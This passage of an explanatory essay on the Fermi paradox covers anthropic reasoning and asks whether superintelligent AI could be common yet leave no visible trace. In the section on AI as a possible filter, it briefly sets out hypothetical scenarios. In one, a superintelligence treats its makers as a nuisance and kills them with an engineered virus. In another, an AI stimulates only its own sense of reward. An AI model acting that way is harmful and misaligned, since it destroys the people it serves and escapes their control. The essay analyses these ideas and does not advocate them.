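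| Where the filter is | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Between our stage and the last | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The third world has three civilisations in our position, and each of the others has one. The self-indication assumption therefore raises the probability that the filter lies ahead from a third to three fifths. With a million planets instead of three, the third world would be a million times as likely as either of the others. Grace concludes that humanity's bright future is probably an illusion.

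The result of self-sampling depends on the reference class. If it contains only civilisations at our stage, all of them see what we see in all three worlds, so the probability of a late filter remains a third. If it counts civilisations at all three stages equally, a random member is at our stage with a probability of 1/3, 1/5 or 3/7 in the three worlds, which raises the chance of a late filter to 45%. If the planet that spreads through space also has a thousand times as many people as the others, the chance is about 60%, as with self-indication. Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), examined three principles of this kind and found that all of them can raise the estimated risk of extinction, but self-sampling gives different results for some parameters.

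These rules also determine how strong the rarity reply is. A universe where life begins on one planet in a thousand contains vastly more people in our position than an equally large one where it begins on one in 10^30. Self-indication therefore removes most of the weight that Sandberg and colleagues put on extreme rarity. Few civilisations can have expanded visibly, since we see none, so the remaining possibility is that many reach our stage and almost none expand.

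Self-indication favours slow expansion for the same reason that it favours rare expansion. Olson and Ord show that it divides the prior probability of each expansion speed v by v³. Someone who began with even odds between 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the slower speed. But slow expansions are easy to see, so an empty sky raises the probability of the faster speed. If our surveys would have detected every visible expansion, the odds return to even. If they would have detected only a tenth, the slower speed still has a probability of 88%. So someone who accepts self-indication cannot easily use near-light speed to explain the empty sky unless the surveys have been thorough.

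Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model under both rules in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. With self-indication, there are almost certainly many grabby civilisations in the part of the universe our future can affect. With self-sampling, there is about an 85% chance that there are none, unless planets around long-lived stars can definitely support advanced life. Much of the disagreement about whether other civilisations exist therefore comes from the choice between two philosophical principles, and more observations may not resolve it.

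Neither principle is easy to accept. If two theories of physics fit every experiment equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, self-indication makes that theory a trillion times as likely. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument, which says that if you are a random member of all the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the very first, so humanity probably doesn't have an enormous future. According to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, anyone who rejects self-indication has to accept this argument.

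Hanson and colleagues' model has a related problem. It explains why humanity is early among civilisations, but if grabby civilisations contain many people, it implies that each of us is extraordinarily early among individuals. Aaronson points out that there could be trillions of times as many experiences inside the expanding regions as outside them, but Hanson takes it as given that ours are outside.

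The main reply to Grace is that self-indication also favours the idea that we live in a computer simulation. A civilisation that spread through space could use a small part of its computing power to simulate people at our stage of history. If it simulated a trillion times as many people with experiences like ours as exist outside simulations, self-indication would favour a universe with such a civilisation by a trillion to one over a universe where every civilisation dies out early. Those simulations exist only if some civilisation gets past the filter. Cook agrees that self-indication no longer implies that civilisations are doomed when he includes simulations in his model.

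One of Cook's readers answered that this is little comfort, since a simulation of our period would probably end before we could spread through space. If we assume we are not in a simulation, Grace's argument applies again. But it doesn't show whether the filter stops civilisations before or after they build superintelligence, though Grace doubts that AI is the filter.

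## Could advanced AI be common yet leave nothing to see?

Many civilisations within range of our telescopes may have had time to build superintelligence without any of them becoming visible. Perhaps AI destroys its makers, or advanced civilisations prefer to stay small, or they are waiting for a colder universe. Each of these explanations has to hold for nearly every civilisation, and only some of them would prevent an intelligence explosion.

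### Ten invisible civilisations

Suppose, for illustration, that each of those three explanations has an independent one in ten chance of applying to any given civilisation. The chance that at least one applies, and the civilisation stays invisible, is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That would explain one missing civilisation fairly well, but the chance that ten independent civilisations all stay invisible is 0.27^10, or about two in a million.

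| Chance that each civilisation stays invisible | Chance that all of 10 do | Chance that all of 100 do | Chance that all of 10,000 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.0002% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

An explanation that works for nine civilisations in ten is therefore enough only if there are a few civilisations, not thousands. But the calculation assumes that their fates are independent. A single cause that affected all civilisations in the same way could keep them invisible however many there were.

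### Does AI destroy civilisations before they spread?

Michael Garrett, one of the astronomers who checked the Project Hephaistos candidates, thinks AI may be such a cause. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) starts from the premise that AI advances faster than space travel. AI is mostly a problem of computation, which better AI can help solve. A self-sustaining colony on another planet needs energy, new materials and protection from a harsh environment, which might take centuries to arrange. So a civilisation faces the dangers of AI while all its members still live on one planet.

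Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. Rival groups might build AI into their weapons before it becomes superintelligent, and decisions made at machine speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance and release an engineered virus. Garrett suggests that a civilisation typically lasts only 100 to 200 years after it becomes able to communicate by radio.

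Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1. Optimistic values for life, intelligence and technology contribute another factor of 0.1, although Garrett notes that biologists often suggest far lower values. The number of civilisations sending out radio signals at any time is then 0.01 × L, where L is the lifetime in years. For this lifetime, that gives one or two in the galaxy, few enough that searches for radio signals would probably have missed them.

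This explains the missing radio signals much better than the missing expansion. If the galaxy has 0.01 × L civilisations at any time, a new one arises about once a century, which adds up to 50 million over five billion years. If each had more than about a 6 in 100 million chance of expanding visibly, the chance that none ever did would be below 5%. Garrett writes that almost all civilisations collapse, but "almost all" of 50 million could still leave thousands of exceptions.

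Some civilisations might also get more than one chance. If a war left survivors who rebuilt within 10,000 years, their planet could go through hundreds of attempts in a few million years. Even if each attempt had a 99% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 500 failures in a row would be less than 1%. Self-destruction therefore works as an explanation only if it is usually permanent as well as nearly universal.

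(Radio signals could also disappear without any disaster. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which we could detect a civilisation. But a change of radio equipment would not hide a civilisation that had surrounded its galaxy's stars with computers.)

### An AI that outlives its makers

In Garrett's second scenario, the superintelligence survives, and nothing obvious stops it from expanding. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration", since machines can endure long journeys and harsh conditions. An AI killing its makers therefore doesn't explain why astronomers see no machines.

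Robin Hanson argued that there is a substantial chance of some disaster that would keep humanity from ever making visible use of the resources in space. He added that the disaster can't be a hostile superintelligence, "because that should be visible". His remark prompted Gregory Lewis to write *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. One of Lewis's readers concluded that if a large filter lies ahead, it must be some other danger, perhaps one that nobody has identified.

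Even a small part of the filter could ruin humanity's prospects if it lies ahead. Hanson (2010), in *Beware future filters*, notes that astronomers can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none has produced a visible civilisation. The whole filter must therefore cut a star's odds of producing one by at least 20 orders of magnitude. If only a tenth of those orders of magnitude lie ahead, humanity's chance of spreading visibly is less than 1%.

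In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Katja Grace reaches the same conclusion as Lewis. An AI that took over the reachable universe would have passed the entire Great Filter, so anyone who thinks part of the filter may lie ahead should find such an AI less likely. The self-indication assumption strengthens this conclusion because it makes a filter ahead of us more likely. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should expect such an AI if AIs fall outside the reference class, but not if they belong to it.

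Grace's argument applies only to AI that spreads through space. It doesn't count against an intelligence explosion that stayed on its home planet, because that would leave the rest of the filter in place.

The AI could also be destroyed along with its makers. The nuclear war Garrett describes would destroy data centres and power stations too. Or an AI might wipe out its makers before it could maintain the factories and electricity grids it depended on. Garrett finds it hard to imagine this happening to a superintelligence, but it could happen to a less capable AI. To explain why we see nothing, though, nearly every civilisation would have to be destroyed while its AI was capable enough to destroy it but not yet capable enough to replace its workers.

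Another of Lewis's readers suggested that an AI might survive but have no use for distant resources, for example because it only stimulates its own sense of reward. This is possible for some AIs, but to explain why we see nothing, it again has to be true of almost all of them.

A war that came before superintelligence would prevent an intelligence explosion. If such wars happened to nearly every civilisation, the sky argument's conclusion that superintelligence is very hard to reach would be correct, though because of politics rather than computing. But an AI that killed its makers and then lost interest in the universe might well have gone through a complete intelligence explosion first.

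### Evidence for two dangers that exclude each other

If humanity can't face both a future filter and an expanding AI, evidence for both should make us suspicious of that evidence. *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2019) uses Bayesian models to show that people with convincing evidence for both dangers should possibly be more optimistic about humanity's survival than people with convincing evidence for only one.

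A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future filter will destroy humanity, a 10% chance that an expanding AI will, and an 80% chance that neither will. Experts study both dangers. There is a 50% chance that their methods are perfect and a 50% chance that they are worthless, in which case the experts have a 50% chance of raising an alarm about each danger, whether or not it is real.

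If the experts raise only one alarm, their methods may be good, and the probability of disaster rises from 20% to about 43%. If they raise both alarms, their methods must be worthless, because experts with perfect methods would never report two dangers that exclude each other. The probability of disaster then goes back to 20%.

The evidence for the two dangers comes from different fields, so a mistake in astronomy would not show that AI researchers are wrong. The two dangers can also coexist, since many civilisations might die in wars while a few produce expanding AIs that are still too far away to see. Miller's result is best read as a warning against adding up the two risks as if they were independent.

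### Reasons to stay small or cold

An AI that survives might have good reasons not to spread. Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury proposed one in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006). They assumed that advanced civilisations come to care mainly about processing information. Colder computers can erase more bits per joule, so such civilisations would tend to move towards the dark outer parts of the galaxy, where astronomers have rarely looked for them.

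Moving outwards brings only a modest gain. Starlight keeps the dust between stars at around 20 kelvins in galaxies like ours, and the cosmic background is at 2.7 kelvins, so colder surroundings could improve efficiency by a factor of about seven at most. A computer that does a lot of work is also warmed mainly by its own waste heat, and its builders can cool it anywhere by giving it larger radiators. Wright's calculations suggest that a civilisation with limited material might prefer a hot, compact machine close to its star. Some civilisations may well move outwards, but the incentive is too weak to move all of them, and it gives them no reason to leave the inner galaxy's energy unused.

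John Smart's transcension hypothesis provides a stronger reason to stay compact. As Ivliev summarises it, advanced civilisations move inward, towards dense and efficient computation, instead of outward to other stars. One advantage of density is that signals arrive sooner. To a machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person, a signal crossing a one-kilometre computer at the speed of light would seem to take about three seconds. A message to the nearest star and its reply would seem to take more than eight million years. Distant colonies might not be very useful to such a machine.

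But a small computer that used the whole output of a star would still have to get rid of that much heat, so it could still be bright. Transcension therefore explains the empty sky only if these civilisations use little power, or put their heat somewhere we can't see it, such as a black hole. It also doesn't explain why none of them would send out a few machines as a backup while keeping most of their computing at home.

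A third reason to stay small is that more resources might bring hardly any benefit. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) cites studies in which people's life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, so each tenfold increase in income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing if they eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources used, as logarithms do.

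Vallstrom adds that evolution should make wealthy societies more cooperative, because they lose little by sharing resources that bring them little extra benefit. Superintelligent AIs would face similar pressures, and would need a very good reason to do anything with as much impact as using up a galaxy. Evolution also doesn't have to favour fast reproduction. Human birth rates have fallen as people have grown richer, and the number of births worldwide peaked in 2012.

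Diminishing returns from energy use are one of the few explanations that offer a common cause, but they are too weak a reason not to expand. If each tenfold increase in energy adds one unit of benefit, going from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the Sun adds 13 units, and going from the Sun to the whole galaxy adds nearly as many, about ten. Expansion may also take few resources, because a civilisation has to build only the first self-copying machines. In Vallstrom's own simulation, probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the Milky Way from near its centre in about 500,000 years.

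Evidence about human satisfaction may also have little bearing on AI. Someone who has a large house gains little from another, but an AI that wants as many paperclips or calculations as possible gains just as much from the last star as from the first. Existing AIs already behave differently from one another. In research that Vallstrom cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only weakly, and GPT-4o failed to cooperate. If three models built by people within about a year differed that much, AIs from unrelated planets could differ far more.

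All three proposals leave an intelligence explosion possible. Ćirković and Bradbury, Smart, and Vallstrom all expect advanced civilisations to become largely or entirely computational, and Vallstrom argues explicitly that superintelligence is feasible. If any of them is right, the absence of visible computation is no evidence against an explosion.

### Spreading without being noticed

Ivliev thinks it unlikely that every civilisation would stay at home, and argues that the ones that leave could be very hard to see. The argument is partly a reply to Sergey Popov, who proposed in 2026 that civilisations will hand more and more of their decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in building a galactic empire for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks a rational AI would still want backups.

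The reasoning fits into a short formula. Backups are worth making if

p × V > c,

where p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation with no backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. A Type I civilisation that launched one 10-kilogram probe a year at one per cent of the speed of light would spend about one part in seven billion of its energy on launches. If it valued its survival as much as everything it could do with its energy, even a one in a billion chance of catastrophe would justify the cost.

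This makes the decision look easier than it is, because the formula assumes that the probes would work and leaves out the danger they could pose. A civilisation might fear that its copies would change over millions of years and return as rivals. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that self-copying probes without limits could infect the galaxy. Ivliev replies that builders could limit how often the machines copy themselves. Even if each probe produced only two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years. Some civilisations would accept that risk and others wouldn't, but a single one that did could spread probes across the galaxy.

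Such an expansion could be almost invisible. The probes might hibernate most of the time, communicate rarely and use little local material. One could be on the Moon, on an asteroid or in a stable orbit around the Sun. The best orbital photographs of the Moon show details down to about half a metre, so a small probe could be hidden within a single pixel. The grabby aliens model would not apply to civilisations like this, because it assumes that expansion visibly changes a region.

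Ivliev, however, thinks the simplest explanation is that no old civilisation capable of such an expansion ever arose close enough to reach us. The alternatives are that civilisations expand very sparsely, that their machines are here but too faint to detect, or that ethical or social limits stop them all from sending probes.

This caution is justified, because Ivliev's objection to universal restraint also applies to universal quietness. If civilisations' values differ enough that some will send out backups, some will probably also want the energy of many stars. An expanding civilisation would have to stay quiet everywhere for millions of years, even though its colonies would be too far apart to control each other closely. Any colony that began using much more energy and making many more copies would soon outnumber the quiet ones. Some civilisations could plausibly expand quietly, and an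 intelligence explosion would still be possible if they did, but this does not explain why none behave differently.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that civilisations might be saving their energy. Some animals aestivate, sleeping through the hot season. An advanced civilisation might similarly wait for the universe to cool, because Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, is lower at lower temperatures.

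As the universe expands, its background radiation will cool from 2.7 kelvins to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvins, the lowest temperature possible in an accelerating universe. A joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. The temperature will halve about every 12 billion years, so the hundred halvings needed for this gain would mean waiting more than a trillion years.

A sleeping civilisation could leave most stars shining. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only about 0.7% of its mass as energy, so a civilisation that learned to convert the rest would still have most of its fuel. But it would have to protect its stores from thieves and accidents. Each 12 billion years of waiting doubles the computation it can get from those stores, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything in that time is below one half. It would also have to collect matter from distant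 galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of reach, and astronomers might notice that.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that a civilisation need not wait for the universe to cool. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to move disorder out of a computer and into surroundings at a given temperature. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that a civilisation could send the disorder only into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder. That may be true in the far future, but today's universe is full of matter that is much more orderly than it could be and can absorb the disorder instead.

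Order is the resource a civilisation ultimately runs out of, and waiting for colder surroundings doesn't create more. A blank computer memory is a simple example. A machine can clear a random bit by swapping it for a zero from the blank memory. The swap loses no information, so it needs no minimum amount of energy, but it uses up one blank bit. A store of a trillion zeros can therefore clear at most a trillion random bits, whether it is used today or in a trillion years.

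If this is right, civilisations lose their main reason to wait. Some might still wait for other reasons, but nothing would push all of them to make the same choice. Even if waiting were beneficial, impatient civilisations could use the energy that others left unused. The hypothesis also assumes that civilisations can reach the limits of technology. It could therefore help explain why we see no superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible.

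### Could one cause stop everyone?

Readers replying to Lewis's post suggested a few causes that would affect every civilisation without requiring them all to agree. One is an old civilisation that has buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet in the galaxy and destroys anyone who tries to take the galaxy over. Another reader thought such a civilisation might let species get as far as ours but no further. This explanation needs only one civilisation with unusual goals, but that civilisation must have expanded everywhere without leaving any visible sign.

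Another suggestion is that every technological civilisation might eventually run the same physics experiment, with a result that nobody could foresee and that wrecks the planet. The accident would destroy any AI there too. This would prevent an intelligence explosion only if civilisations usually ran the experiment before they built superintelligence.

The most mundane suggestion is that a starship can't carry the industry needed to make advanced machines. That industry includes mines, refineries, chip factories and a great deal of specialised equipment, each of which depends on the others. If the smallest self-sustaining industry is too large to send to another star, a civilisation can spread only as far as it can ship spare parts. It could still go through an intelligence explosion at home and even build a Dyson sphere, which existing searches could easily have missed.

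How seriously to take a cause that would hide every civilisation depends mostly on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that civilisations are too rare to see and that ten are close enough to see. If there are ten, they think there is a 5% chance that a universal cause hides them all, and that otherwise each has an independent 27% chance of staying hidden. After seeing nothing, they should put the probability of rarity at about 95% and that of a universal cause at about 5%. The probability that ten civilisations all stayed hidden independently falls to about two in a million.

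The empty sky therefore nearly doubles the probability of a universal cause, from 2.5% to about 5%, but it raises the probability of rarity by the same factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* points out that people usually consider universal causes because they would explain the silence, not because there is independent evidence for them. Someone who finds it plausible that life is rare needs a separate reason to believe in a universal cause.

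People may at least be able to test the idea that industry can't travel. The builders of the planned orbital data centres also hope to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon from local materials. Ivliev guesses that in 50 to 200 years humanity could have space industry that maintains and extends itself, along with probes able to reach nearby stars. If engineers make such an industry small enough to launch, this explanation will be much harder to believe.
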